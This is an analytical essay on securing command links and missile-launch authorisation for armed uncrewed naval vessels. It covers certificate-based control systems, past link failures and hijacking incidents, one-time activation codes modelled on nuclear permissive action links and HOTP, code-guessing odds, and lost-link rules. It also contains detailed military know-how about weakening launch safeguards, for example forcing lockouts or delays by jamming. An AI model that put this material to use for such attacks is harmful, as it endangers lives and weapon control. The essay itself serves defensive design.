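Uncrewed systems have been controlled from shore over a known long distance, though without weapons. *Naval Engineers Control Unmanned Vessels Across Countries from Mission Operation Center* (Holloway, 2025) reports that in April 2025 the US 6th Fleet controlled uncrewed systems off Troia, Portugal, from a temporary centre in Naples, roughly 2,000 kilometres away. One of the engineers praised the system for letting a single operator command craft in the air, on the surface and underwater at the same time. This reduces the number of operators needed, but an authoriser who is also overseeing several other vehicles can give less attention to each launch.

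### A secure design for army vehicles

Public descriptions of naval control links lack the detail to show how a secure one works, so the example here is an army prototype. In *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025) describe NC2S (New Command and Control System), which they developed with the Portuguese Army. They wanted to use commercial uncrewed vehicles, many of which take orders in a format called MAVLink that has no encryption or authentication. Military radios encrypt the traffic, but if an enemy captures a control station, the station's radio will still transmit whatever orders the enemy enters.

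NC2S closes that gap by separating a controller's identity from its authority. An offline office issues each commander, control station and vehicle a *certificate*, a signed file that ties its name and network address to its public key. The senior commander then signs a *credential* for each link. The credential names the two parties, lists what the first may order the second to do, and sets a start and end time. Staff load the certificates and keys in one secure place before the mission.

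A control station connects to a vehicle in these steps:

1. Each side presents its certificate, and each checks the other's signature, dates, name and address, and whether the certificate appears on a list of cancelled ones. This is *mutual authentication*. A false vehicle fails it, and so does a false controller.
2. The station sends its credential through the encrypted connection. The vehicle checks the commander's signature, the dates, the keys of both parties and a second list, of cancelled credentials.
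3. The two sides compare clocks.
4. Each combines its own private key with the other's public key, which gives both the same secret without either sending it. From that secret they calculate two session keys, one for each direction.

Every later message has a timestamp and a tag made with a session key. The receiver discards duplicates and any message outside a 400-millisecond window, and it checks that the credential allows that type of order. When a session key is about to expire, one side asks for a new one and the other replies with a fresh random number. Both sides combine this number with the original secret to make the new key, so the key itself never crosses the link. The vehicle keeps the old key until it receives a message that matches the new one, in case the reply was lost.

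The commander can transfer control of a vehicle from one station to another in two ways. If an enemy may have captured the first station, the commander cancels its credential and connects the second. If both stations are trustworthy and already connected, the commander sends them new credentials that give one station control and allow the other only to watch. The second method is usually quicker because neither station has to reconnect.

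Rebolo and colleagues measured these operations in a laboratory, first over Wi-Fi and then with a tactical radio on the commander's link.

| Operation | Wi-Fi | Tactical radio on the commander's link |
|---|---|---|
| Test message, out and back | 0.006 s | 0.84 to 0.97 s |
| New connection from commander to control station | 0.3 s | 16.1 s |
| Handover by cancelling and reconnecting | 0.27 to 0.30 s | 1.2 to 1.8 s |
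| Handover by changing permissions | 0.05 to 0.09 s | 1.0 to 1.8 s |
| Key renewal at the control station | 0.06 s | 1.5 s |

The cryptography took about 1 to 3 milliseconds a message, so the radio caused nearly all the delay. The radio link lost at most about 1.3% of messages. It carried about 5 kilobits a second, which was more than enough for orders, at about 250 bits a second, but too little for the vehicle's full stream of reports, at 32 kilobits a second.

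These results are encouraging, but the tests had limits that matter at sea. The "vehicle" was a laptop, and its link to the control station stayed on Wi-Fi in every test. The handover figures therefore don't cover a vehicle on a slow link, and they leave out the time a person needs to press the buttons. If a missile vessel took 16 seconds to connect, that would use up more than a quarter of its minute. The vessel should either keep a connection open or accept a signed order that needs no connection. The 400-millisecond window is also tight, because signal travel through a geostationary satellite takes up 250 of those milliseconds unless the two ends allow for the delay when they compare clocks.

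The researchers assessed the design's security by argument and did not attack the prototype. That security depends on the senior commander's terminal, which they assume to be safe. Cancelling a captured station works only once the new list reaches the vehicle, and an enemy who jams the link can delay the list. Because all the session keys come from one long-term secret, someone who extracts that secret could also forge messages under later keys. The researchers leave fixing this weakness, and adding active defences against attempts to flood or block the system, to future work.

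For weapon release, the most important limit is that a credential lets a station give a whole class of orders for a set period. If that class included "fire", the commander would in effect have approved an unlimited number of launches until the credential expired. A navy could use NC2S to decide who controls the vessel, but it would still need a separate signed authorisation for each missile, which the release check itself would verify.

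### Three ways these links have failed

The best-known failures of long-range links are very different from one another, and a defence against one may do nothing about the next.

In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that US forces in Iraq had found video from American Predator drones on militants' laptops. The militants had used cheap commercial software to record the video, which was sent unencrypted. Officials reported no sign that anyone had interfered with the aircraft. Encrypting a missile vessel's link prevents an enemy from viewing its video in the same way and learning which ship the authoriser is watching.

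On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, attackers disabled ground equipment used by customers of the American satellite company Viasat. They entered the network that managed the customers' modems and sent commands that overwrote part of the modems' memory, putting tens of thousands of them out of action across Europe. In Germany, operators lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The satellite was undamaged, and encrypting messages would not have helped because the modems could no longer receive them. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia. Customers ashore could wait for replacement modems, but an uncrewed vessel would already need to have a second modem aboard, of a different make and inaccessible to the company that manages the first.

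The third kind of failure happens without enemy action. *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by Marine Link, reports that a worldwide Starlink outage in August 2025 left two dozen uncrewed US Navy vessels drifting off California for almost an hour. Four months earlier, the network had struggled when the Navy used it to control several boats and aircraft at once. A Navy safety report on those tests said that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and it also faulted radios and a network system from two other suppliers. A fleet launching a salvo from many vessels would load the network in the same way, just when it most needed the link.

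In October 2026, a new speed limit interrupted Ukrainian satellite links. On the night of the 14th, Ukrainian units found that their terminals lost connection at high speed. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense is trying to determine the reason* (2026) reports a limit of about 160 kilometres an hour, with some units losing contact at as little as 72. The terminals used Starshield, a military service that SpaceX operates and the Pentagon funds, according to PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026). One Ukrainian commander had dozens of drones in the air when the video broke up. Many crashed, at a cost of more than $1 million, and his unit stopped operations for three days, according to Báo Mới's *Máy bay không người lái Ukraine 'rụng như sung'* (2026).

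Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limit. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) says that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House. In Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026), an anonymous White House source denies any involvement, while Musk says that the US military and ultimately the president decide the limits. It is also unclear when the limit ended. Ukraine's defence ministry said on 15 October that the system was working again, but pilots said on 23 October that the limit was still in place. President Zelensky announced soon afterwards that speeds were back to normal.

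A missile vessel at 30 knots travels at 56 kilometres an hour, so this limit would not have cut it off, but it could have cut off the aircraft that was tracking the target. Whoever can set a speed limit remotely can presumably also set limits by area or type of customer.

There are also legal limits on what a commercial link may carry. On 24 October Musk wrote that Starlink, as distinct from Starshield, had never permitted offensive drone strikes and that Ukraine had broken its terms of service. Scripps News' *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026) reports that Ukrainian officials dispute this. Either way, a navy that plans to send launch orders over a commercial service needs a contract that explicitly permits it. The provider may also have its own reasons to restrict armed craft. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Drone Boats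 Fitted With Illicit Starlink Terminals* reports that Russia has covertly used the same network for its boats.

### Has an enemy ever taken over a military control link?

There is no confirmed public case of an armed military craft accepting an enemy's orders over a protected control link, although people sometimes cite two incidents as examples.

In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170 surveillance drone, largely intact, and claimed to have brought it down by electronic means. An Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that Iran had jammed the link and fed the aircraft false navigation signals, so that it miscalculated its position. American officials blamed a malfunction. Even in the Iranian account, nobody forged the operator's commands.

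The second case is closer to a takeover but involves a civilian satellite. A US congressional commission reported in 2011 that someone had interfered with NASA's Terra satellite in 2008 and completed every step needed to command it, but had not sent a command. The commission suspected China, which denied it.

Commercial drones with open links are much easier to hijack, and Rebolo and colleagues list hijacking among the dangers of MAVLink. The absence of confirmed military cases is only moderate evidence that good cryptography prevents hijacking. Both the government that lost control of a weapon and the one that took it would have every reason to keep quiet. There have also been few armed uncrewed vessels with long-range links to attack.

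### The argument over distant control

Britain has had the most direct public argument about these links because its planned Type 91 is meant to carry missiles with nobody aboard. The Royal Navy's plans for a hybrid fleet revived an existing debate about how to control such vessels. *Royal Navy's future Large Uncrewed Surface Vessels and the datalink challenge*, a guest article by Jed for the website Navy Lookout, considers how the links might be arranged and whether a very small crew might be better than full autonomy. A few people aboard could authorise a launch over a wired connection, but the navy would be putting them on a ship designed to be put at risk.

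In *The Royal Navy's future Large Uncrewed Surface Vessels and the cultural obstacles*, Bell (2026), a Royal Australian Navy officer, suggests that naval culture may be a bigger barrier than satellite bandwidth. He is surely right about bandwidth for the release order, since a 500-byte message will fit through almost any link. Steve Prest, a retired Royal Navy commodore, also thinks the hard part is settling who or what makes which decisions, when and where, rather than the hardware.

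Jennifer Parker, writing for Australia's Lowy Institute, raises a stronger objection. She argues that even if the vessels can run themselves for a time, sending them target data and authorising engagements will depend on communications staying reliable while an enemy tries to disrupt them. She calls this "a considerable risk" and says experiments have not resolved it. Spare bandwidth or a change of culture would not address her objection, because it concerns reliability.

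The Royal Navy's answer is to have more routes. According to the Royal Navy (2026), it tested a mesh network that does not depend on one hub or on traditional satellite links in an exercise at Portsmouth called Trident Sprint. Forces News reports that the mesh connected uncrewed boats, drones, Wildcat helicopters and headquarters ashore over low-bandwidth links. The design suits a group of ships near one another. It is less useful to an authoriser 3,000 kilometres away, because the few members with that range become hubs, and an enemy will look for them first.

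There are good reasons to accept the difficulty of long-range control. No crewed ship has to stay within 37 kilometres of the uncrewed vessel or transmit near the enemy. The vessel can receive a satellite broadcast without transmitting, if headquarters can wait for its report. An authoriser ashore can also consult a lawyer, compare several sources on the target and call a senior commander. These checks take time, however. If a lawyer, an intelligence officer and an admiral each need a minute in turn, they use three of the five minutes for which the target's position remains usable. The extra information is also likely to be scarcest in battles where the authoriser most needs it.

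If the launch order is digitally signed from end to end, a compromised ground station can stop a launch but can't cause one, so the number of intermediaries is a fairly weak objection. Dependence on a company or a foreign government is harder to remove by design. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Reuters that "you accept those vulnerabilities" in return for a service that works everywhere. That argument is persuasive for patrols and surveys, where a vessel that drifts for an hour loses only that hour. It is much less persuasive for the only link to a loaded launcher, especially for an ally that has no say in the decision to restrict it. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine’s Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reports one unhappy ally's view that a paying customer expects the service to work.

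The most serious objection is that one breach ashore can affect many vessels. If 30 vessels with 16 missiles each accept orders from the same headquarters, an intruder who controls its signing terminal could try to launch all 480 missiles. A navy can reduce this danger by having each vessel accept orders only from the authorisers assigned to its patrol, and by having the release check limit how many launches each authoriser can order per hour. It could also require orders from shore to carry two signatures from separate buildings, though some orders would then arrive too late.

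A second route helps against blocking only if it is separate from the first. Suppose the satellite link delivers 90% of orders on time and high-frequency radio delivers 70%. If their failures are independent, 97% of orders will arrive on time by at least one route, which meets the requirement of 95%. But if both routes start from the same shore network, and that network is down 3% of the time, the figure falls to 94%. A second cable out of the headquarters may then be the cheapest improvement.

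## One-time activation codes

A one-time activation code works without a continuous link. The vessel can patrol for weeks with its missiles locked and receive the code in one short message when somebody decides to fire. A second launch needs another code, even if it follows a few seconds later.

There does not seem to be a published design of this kind for an armed uncrewed vessel. A navy would have to assemble one from parts that already work elsewhere, mainly nuclear weapon locks, computer logins and digital signatures.

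### The closest published schemes

Musandu (2014), in *Humanitarian Algorithms*, proposed a "codified key" for armed robots. Each key lists the weapon, the target, the target's characteristics and a time stamp, and the robot makes a new key every time it senses a target, even one it has sensed before. A release code ought to cover nearly the same information. But the robot generates the key from its own sensor data, and several of the rules the key can trigger start an attack without human approval. The robot invites a human operator to carry out the attack under only one rule.

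The patent *System and method for authorizing and executing safe semi-autonomous engagement* describes a system that keeps a person in the loop. Its remote weapon fires only if activation, arming and trigger signals are all present, and software sends the trigger signal after an operator has confirmed the engagement at a control panel. Like separate arming and firing messages, this protects better against accidents than against theft.

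*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes hardware aboard an uncrewed craft that checks each action against a mission plan and blocks any action outside it, with or without a live link. Its example is a fictional search-and-rescue flight. The commander gives permission in advance through the plan. On a missile vessel, this would mean approving an area and a period, which the working requirement rules out. The Naval Postgraduate School's signed and encrypted orders also cover a mission rather than a single launch.

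### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent in service is the *permissive action link* on American nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, defines it as a device that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code.

The lock dates from the Cold War, when the United States kept nuclear weapons in allied countries, sometimes on allied aircraft with a single American sentry nearby. According to Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the original worry was about the allies themselves. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe in June 1962. American officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and feared that a lock would make the weapons less reliable. They accepted the locks because locked weapons could go closer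 to the front with less risk that Soviet forces would capture and use them. The same argument applies to uncrewed vessels, which a navy may send to places where it risks losing them.

The first locks were mechanical combination locks. *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (US Department of State, 1975) describes the coded switches that followed as "supplements to the administrative controls", the rules about who may handle and use the weapons. By 2004 the newest locks took codes of 6 or 12 digits, with separate codes for arming different groups of weapons, disarming them and testing the lock. Too many wrong codes permanently disabled the weapon.

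Missile submarines are a closer match for an uncrewed vessel than bombs in a bunker. Their crews need an authorisation code from outside the submarine before they can launch. The US Navy added this control to its submarines only in the 1990s. Until then it had relied on procedures that involved most of the crew, and an uncrewed vessel cannot use those.

American nuclear weapons follow a design rule that also suits uncrewed vessels. They contain a switch that responds only to a signal showing human intent, and the Department of Defense does not allow the weapon to store that signal, so a person has to enter it. Bellovin draws the same lesson about the coded locks, since an attacker cannot learn how to arm the weapon by taking the lock apart if the vital secret is somewhere else.

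The comparison is poor in other respects. A permissive action link's code can unlock a whole group of weapons and stays valid until someone changes it, so it is not a one-time code. Nobody has fired a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so people have hardly ever needed the codes in a hurry, while a missile fleet might need dozens in one night. Nuclear weapons also have guards, and at least two screened and trained people must be present whenever anyone has access to one, whereas an uncrewed vessel has nobody aboard to guard it.

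The biggest difference is who can try a code. To enter a wrong code into a nuclear bomb, a thief generally has to reach the bomb or the aircraft carrying it, whereas anyone within range can try a code on a vessel that accepts them by radio. Permanent disablement makes sense for the bomb, but on the vessel it would let an enemy make 16 missiles useless with a handful of false messages.

Locks also fail when their operators don't want them. Bellovin repeats a well-known claim that the launch code for American land-based missiles was once 00000000, supposedly because commanders feared that a secret code would not reach the crews in time. The US Air Force has told Congress that it never used such a code to enable a missile. If the claim is true, officers removed the protection against false release because they were worried about denied release, and a navy whose codes often arrive late should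 expect its crews to look for similar shortcuts.

### A list agreed in advance

In the simplest design, staff generate a list of random codes before the vessel sails, perhaps three for each of the 16 missiles, and give all 48 to the authoriser. To launch missile 5, the authoriser sends the first unused code for that missile, and the release check marks it as used.

If the vessel stores the codes as they are, anyone who captures it can read all 48. The vessel can instead store a one-way fingerprint of each code, calculate the fingerprint of any code it receives and check for a match. This protects the codes only if they are long, because a laptop can calculate the fingerprints of all one million six-digit codes in about a second. A random 128-bit code has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which is too many to try, so the stored fingerprints are of no practical use to a captor.

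Staff write the list before anyone knows what the targets will be, so a code on it, however long, cannot show which target the authoriser intended. An enemy who blocks an order and keeps its unused code could try to attach that code to different coordinates.

### Codes from a counter or a clock

Login tokens avoid the list by calculating each code when someone needs it. M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, published the usual method, which engineers know by its document number, RFC 4226. The token and the computer that checks it share a secret key K and a counter C, and each code is

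HOTP(K, C) = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, C))

The calculation goes like this:

1. HMAC-SHA-1, a function that mixes a key with a message, turns K and C into 160 bits that nobody can predict without the key.
2. The last four of those bits determine where to start reading, and the next step uses 31 bits from that point as a number.
3. The number is divided by a million, and the remainder is the six-digit code. In the published example the number is 1,357,872,921, so the code is 872921.

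Someone who has observed many earlier codes can still only guess the next one, as long as the key stays secret.

The token adds one to its counter whenever it produces a code, but the checking computer does so only when it accepts one. If a code gets lost, the two counters disagree. The checking computer therefore compares each arriving code with the next few it expects, a range called the *look-ahead window*. Ordinary logins lose the occasional code when someone presses the button by mistake, but a missile vessel could lose many in a row to jamming. With a window of 10, ten lost codes would put the eleventh out of range, and the vessel would reject genuine orders even after the jamming stopped. The authoriser's equipment should therefore resend the same code until it gets an answer or the code expires. It can also send the counter's value with the code, so that the release check has only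 one code to compare. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2020) quotes this extension to RFC 4226.

A later document, RFC 6238, replaces the counter with the time, usually in steps of 30 seconds. The codes then expire automatically, but the two clocks must stay synchronised. A clock that drifts by a second a day is off by a full step after a 30-day patrol, so the release check would also have to accept codes from neighbouring steps.

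The counter and the clock share a more serious problem. M'Raihi and colleagues assumed that people carry the tokens and that the checking computer is in a guarded building, and they require its stored secrets to be in a secure area. With an uncrewed vessel, the token is in a headquarters and the checking equipment is alone at sea, holding the same key. This breaks the rule that the secret should be kept elsewhere, and a captor who extracts the key can calculate every future code for the vessel.

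The method also allows every token's key to be derived from one master key. The checking computer holds the master key so that it doesn't have to store a key for each token. A navy, however, must keep the master key ashore and give each vessel only the key derived for it.

### A signed answer to a fresh challenge

The third design avoids storing a useful secret aboard. It uses a *challenge*, a random number that the vessel makes up for one occasion, and a digital signature:

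1. The authoriser's equipment asks for a launch, and the release check replies with a new 128-bit challenge and starts a timer.
2. The authoriser's signing device displays the target, the missile and the other terms of the order.
3. The authoriser approves, and the device signs the terms and the challenge together.
4. The release check verifies the signature, confirms that the challenge is the one it issued, and looks at the timer.
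5. It records the challenge as used and enables the launch.

A recording of the exchange cannot be reused because the vessel will not issue the same challenge again. The vessel does not need an accurate clock, since a simple timer can measure two minutes and false satellite signals cannot reset it. Starting the timer before the authoriser decides is cautious because the time spent deciding counts towards the limit. If the authoriser takes 70 seconds to examine the target, the order has 50 seconds left to arrive.

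The drawback is that the vessel has to transmit, which may reveal its position, and the release now depends on two messages getting through. To let the vessel stay silent at sea, a navy could have it produce a stock of challenges in port and give them to the authoriser. These numbers need not be secret. But a challenge from last month does not show that an order is recent, so the release check would need a reliable clock again.

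| Design | What the vessel stores | What a captor learns from it | Must the vessel transmit? | Must its clock be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of 128-bit codes | Fingerprints of the codes | Nothing that reveals a code | No | Only if the order carries an expiry time |
| Counter | Shared key and counter | Every future code for that vessel | No | Only if the order carries an expiry time |
| Clock | Shared key | Every future code for that vessel | No | Yes |
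| Signed answer | Checking key and current challenge | Nothing that can sign an order | Yes | No, a timer is enough |

As far as is publicly known, nuclear weapons still use ordinary codes rather than public-key signatures. Bellovin reports that a prototype lock built in the late 1980s used such signatures but never entered service. He also points out that a code of 6 or 12 digits is far too short for any known public-key method. An uncrewed vessel has no sailor typing codes into a keypad, so its codes don't need to be that short.

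Even the best design can only delay a captor who has the vessel. The official definition of use control for nuclear explosives, in the Department of Energy's *Use Control*, refers to "precluding or delaying" an unauthorised detonation.

### The odds of a lucky guess

M'Raihi and colleagues estimate the chance that an attacker guesses a valid code as

Sec = s × v / 10^Digit

where s is the number of codes the checking computer would accept at that moment, v is the number of attempts it allows, and Digit is the length of the code. With six digits, a window of 10 and five attempts, the chance is 10 × 5 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000.

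That is acceptable for an office login but poor for a missile, and it gets worse as the number of locks grows. If each of the vessel's 16 missiles allows five attempts, an attacker gets 80, and the chance of unlocking at least one missile is about 1 in 1,250. Across 30 such vessels, the chance is about 1 in 42. It is the same for a single vessel that resets the attempt limits every day of a 30-day patrol. By comparison, the usual limit for accidental failures in a rocket-motor ignition system is one in a million before arming.

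Designers can reduce the chance of a successful guess in three ways. A single allowance of five attempts for the whole vessel brings the chance back to 1 in 20,000. Sending the counter with the code shrinks the window to one code and lowers the chance further, to 1 in 200,000. Each extra digit in the code divides the chance by ten.

A 128-bit code makes all this unnecessary. An attacker who could try a million codes a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²³. The length costs very little, because the 160 bits that HMAC-SHA-1 produces are already longer than that. RFC 4226 cuts them down to six digits only so that a person can read them off a small screen and type them in. (A new design would also use a more modern function than SHA-1.)

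The long code has a second advantage, which may matter more, in that the release check can ignore wrong codes, log them and keep listening, because guessing a 128-bit code is hopeless. With six digits, the check must limit the number of attempts, so eighty wrong codes would lock all 16 missiles. M'Raihi and colleagues suggest a milder alternative in which the computer waits longer after each failure, say adding 5 seconds each time. But an enemy who sent a wrong code as each wait ended could stretch the wait to a full minute in only five and a half minutes, and a minute is all the working requirement allows for a launch. Even with the long code, the check will have to be fast enough to reject a flood of false messages without missing a genuine one.

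### Tying the code to one attack

If a code proves only that somebody approved a launch, it can be used for a different launch from the one approved. The code therefore has to be tied to the facts the authoriser relied on.

| The code must name | What can happen if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| The vessel and the missile | An enemy copies a code for one vessel to another, or one approval launches a different missile from the one the authoriser chose |
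| The target and its position | Somebody attaches a genuine code for a frigate to the position of a ferry |
| The permitted firing area | A vessel that has drifted or received false position signals launches from somewhere the authoriser never considered |
| The expiry time | The launch happens after the target has moved or the authoriser has learned something new |

In the working case, the target moves about 9 kilometres during the missile's 10-minute flight. If an enemy also delays the code by 10 minutes, the target can be anywhere within 18.5 kilometres of its old position, and the circle the missile may have to search grows from about 270 to nearly 1,080 square kilometres.

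The technical remedy is to calculate the code from the facts of the engagement. RFC 4226 lists a data field among its possible extensions, and on a missile vessel that field could hold the vessel, missile, target position, area and expiry time. The code then also works as an authentication tag for those facts. The signing device in the third design achieves the same result by signing all the terms. A list of codes written in port can't be tied to those facts, which is a good reason to use it only as a second lock behind a signed order.

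Besides verifying the signature, the release check has to compare the vessel's position with the permitted area, so it needs a position that an enemy cannot easily falsify. Inertial sensors, which estimate position from the vessel's own movements, can reveal an implausible jump in the satellite position, but their estimates become less accurate over a long patrol.

Some codes unlock a launcher for a short period instead of for a single release. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, uses the term "permission state" for the actions that a weapon's software may take without fresh human input, and warns that an enemy can target this state. A launcher that stays unlocked for ten minutes is in such a state, and anyone who manages to give it orders during that time can fire up to 16 missiles. For strike missiles, a code should therefore unlock only one release.

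### What a short message makes possible

The best argument for codes is that they are short enough to get through when little else can. At 75 bits a second, the slowest high-frequency radio rate considered for the working case, the full 500-byte signed order takes 53 seconds to send, so there is time for only one attempt within the minute. A 128-bit code takes 1.7 seconds, which leaves time for 35 attempts. If interference lets only one attempt in ten succeed and the attempts are independent, the long order arrives 10% of the time and the code more than 97% of the time.

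This comparison is slightly unfair because it leaves out the target's location, which the vessel also needs. The target data can be sent separately and a little earlier, over any available link. If the code depends on those data, nobody can change them without making the code useless, so the authoriser's last message can still be very short.

A 128-bit code that the vessel can check against new target data requires a shared key aboard, which a captor might extract. A common type of digital signature leaves nothing aboard that a captor could use, but it is 512 bits long and takes 6.8 seconds to send at the same rate. Eight attempts fit into the minute, and under the same interference the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 57%. A navy therefore has to choose between resistance to jamming and resistance to capture. For vessels that may go missing for days, the signature seems the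 better choice wherever the radio can carry it.

Even the shortest code takes a long time to reach a craft deep under water. Bellovin gives a rate of one bit a minute for the extremely low-frequency signals that reach submerged submarines. A six-digit code would take 20 minutes and a 128-bit code more than two hours, far longer than an authorisation lasts in the working case. An underwater missile craft would have to come up, or raise an antenna, before anyone could authorise it to fire.

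Operators can also send a code over improvised channels. An officer ashore could read 128 bits over a voice circuit as 26 letters and digits, and someone on the escort could enter and relay them. This would be a method for emergencies, because people make mistakes with such strings. Bellovin notes that safety engineers judged keyboards unsuitable for entering the human-intent signal on nuclear weapons.

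The other advantage is that an enemy has no continuous control session to take over. Sharifi, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management*, describe research in which an attacker could insert commands into a small drone's Wi-Fi link because its encryption was old and easily broken. If the missile vessel keeps no session open, and its release check acts only on a valid code, taking over the link is not enough to launch a missile. However, the vessel will probably still accept navigation orders, and an enemy who can send it into port can take the missiles without the code.

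A brief transmission also gives an enemy less to find and jam, but it does not remove the risk. Sharifi and colleagues warn that some jammers stay quiet until they detect a genuine signal, which makes them harder to notice.

### Theft, delay and launches that nobody can call back

The people who hold activation codes can lose them. According to Bellovin, President Carter's authorisation codes once went to the cleaners, and the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. A list of launch codes is an especially attractive target for theft because a copy works as well as the original and the owner may not notice. A device that calculates each code is safer, particularly if it also requires a PIN. M'Raihi and colleagues describe a version in which the token stores only part of the secret and combines it with what the user types, so a thief who has only the token cannot produce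 a valid code, although one who also captures the user could force them to enter the missing part.

Retrieving a carefully stored code takes time. If two people need 90 seconds to open a safe and take out the code after the authoriser has decided, only 30 seconds of the order's two minutes remain. Nuclear forces accept such procedures, but a missile crew might start opening the safe before the decision, or leave it open. A signing device already on the authoriser's desk avoids much of this, provided the room is secure.

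A code gives the authoriser no view of the target, but this matters little when an aircraft or another ship already supplies one. With one-way codes, the authoriser also learns nothing about the vessel's condition and may not find out whether the missile launched. No public trial seems to have shown a launch in which a code was the only contact with the vessel.

A code is also hard to withdraw. Suppose the authoriser sends four codes for a common launch time 90 seconds later, then sees a hospital ship move behind the target. The authoriser must now send a cancellation, which an enemy or bad weather can block. Once the vessel has the codes, losing the link no longer prevents the launch. The longer the interval between code and launch, the closer the arrangement comes to having a person on the loop. One remedy is to send target data and launch times early but the codes only in the last few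 seconds, at the risk that some arrive too late.

### Adding a code to a link

One-time codes can be used alongside a control link. However, a signed order that names one missile and carries a serial number is already a one-time code. A second code from the same terminal adds almost no security, because whoever controls the terminal can produce both. The second code helps only if a different person sends it from a different device in a different place.

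When a crewed ship is 20 kilometres from the uncrewed vessel, one of two possible arrangements is for the ship to sign the order and headquarters to supply the code. An enemy who captures the ship, or an intruder in its combat system, cannot then launch a weapon alone. However, weapon release also depends on the shore link, which gives up much of the benefit of local control.

In the second, the headquarters signs the order and the nearby ship supplies the code. This looks more useful, because an intruder at the headquarters' signing terminal would also need a code from each vessel's escort. The escort's crew can also see whether strangers have boarded the vessel, which the headquarters may not know. A vessel far from any ship could not work this way.

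| Failure | Signed order over a link | The same, plus a code from a second person and device |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls one terminal | Can cause a false release | Also needs the second device |
| Someone alters the target on the way | The signature fails | The signature fails, and so does the code if it covers the target |
| Someone replays an old order | The release check refuses it | The release check refuses it |
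| An order arrives too late | The expiry time stops it | The expiry time stops it |
| Jamming or a fault | Can prevent a release | Prevents a release more often, because two messages must arrive |
| The authoriser mistakes the target | The launch goes ahead | The second person may object, if they have their own information |

The code therefore deals mainly with the first failure in the table, and sometimes with the last. Requiring it also prevents some launches. If the order arrives 97% of the time and the code 98%, both arrive 95% of the time, which only just meets the working requirement. If the satellite link fails, a code can be acceptable on its own only if, like the order it replaces, it covers one missile, one target, one area and a short time.

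Codes can also protect the vessel's replies. M'Raihi and colleagues suggest that the computer checking a code prove its identity by returning the next code in the sequence. A missile vessel could do this when it accepts an order and again when the missile leaves. An enemy imitating the vessel could not produce either reply without the key. If the authoriser received no reply or a wrong code, they would know that the launch was still in doubt.

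## What the vessel does when contact is lost and when it returns

A control link can be silent for hours without anything being wrong, so the vessel's computers cannot immediately detect a loss of contact. Designers must decide in advance how long a silence must last to count as lost contact, what the vessel may do then, and what must happen before it regains its permissions.

### Noticing that the link has gone

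Headquarters can send short signed messages at regular intervals, and the vessel can receive them without transmitting. Suppose headquarters sends one every 10 seconds and interference destroys one in ten at random. If the vessel treats three missing messages in a row as lost contact, it will raise about eight false alarms a day. If it waits for five, it will raise about one every 13 days, but it will take 50 seconds to detect a real loss.

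During those 50 seconds the vessel operates as if someone could still cancel a launch. Expiry times limit the danger because they take effect whether or not the vessel has detected the loss of contact, which is another reason to keep them short.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | What the vessel does | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and wait | Keeps its missiles locked, stays in its area and listens | Prevents launches while the jamming lasts |
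| Withdraw | Sails to a meeting point, or back to where the link last worked | Drives the vessel away, and may be able to follow it |
| Continue without weapons | Patrols, tracks ships and stores its reports | Prevents launches, but the vessel stays useful |
| Finish an authorised engagement | Launches a missile that someone approved before the loss | Stops the authoriser from cancelling |
| Fire under earlier permission | Chooses targets within an approved area and period | Removes the last person who could stop an attack |

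A vessel with no planned response to a lost link may drift, as two dozen US Navy craft did for almost an hour when Starlink failed in August 2025. An hour would be long enough for a nearby enemy to board a drifting vessel.

Withdrawal suits small drones better than missile vessels. In a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, US Army officer Matthew Corbett describes a fictional reconnaissance mission in which drones lose their links, search a list of preset areas, and then fly back towards their operators until they can report what they found. A missile vessel that withdrew in the same way could lead an enemy to its escort. At 15 knots, it would also retreat 28 kilometres for every hour of jamming. A secret meeting point, different for each patrol, would protect the escort, but the vessel would still leave its patrol area.

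For strike missiles, the best plan is probably to lock them, continue the patrol, and withdraw only after several hours without contact. The choice is harder for a close-range defensive gun, because if it also locked, an enemy could jam the vessel's link and then easily destroy the vessel. The gun could stay active under tight limits, such as firing only at objects that fly faster than 200 metres a second and lower than 100 metres. Those limits exclude ferries, as well as airliners at normal altitudes.

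### The rule on unfinished engagements

The current version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no separate rule for lost communications. The case falls under a more general rule that a weapon system must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing.

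When the link is down, the vessel cannot obtain operator input, so it has to end any engagement that goes past its limits. Losing the link does not by itself require it to stop. If an operator approves an attack on a frigate for the next ten minutes and jamming starts in the third minute, the vessel may still launch in the fourth. Similarly, a vessel approved to attack in an area for six hours may continue for the full six hours without contact.

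The rule is therefore only as strict as the limits people set. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) concludes that the rule prevents the Pentagon from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, which limited only time. The added limit on area is an improvement, but a navy could still choose a very large area.

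An anti-ship missile usually cannot be recalled, so the vessel has to apply the rule before launch. The missile needs its own limits, such as a search area that it may not widen if it finds nothing.

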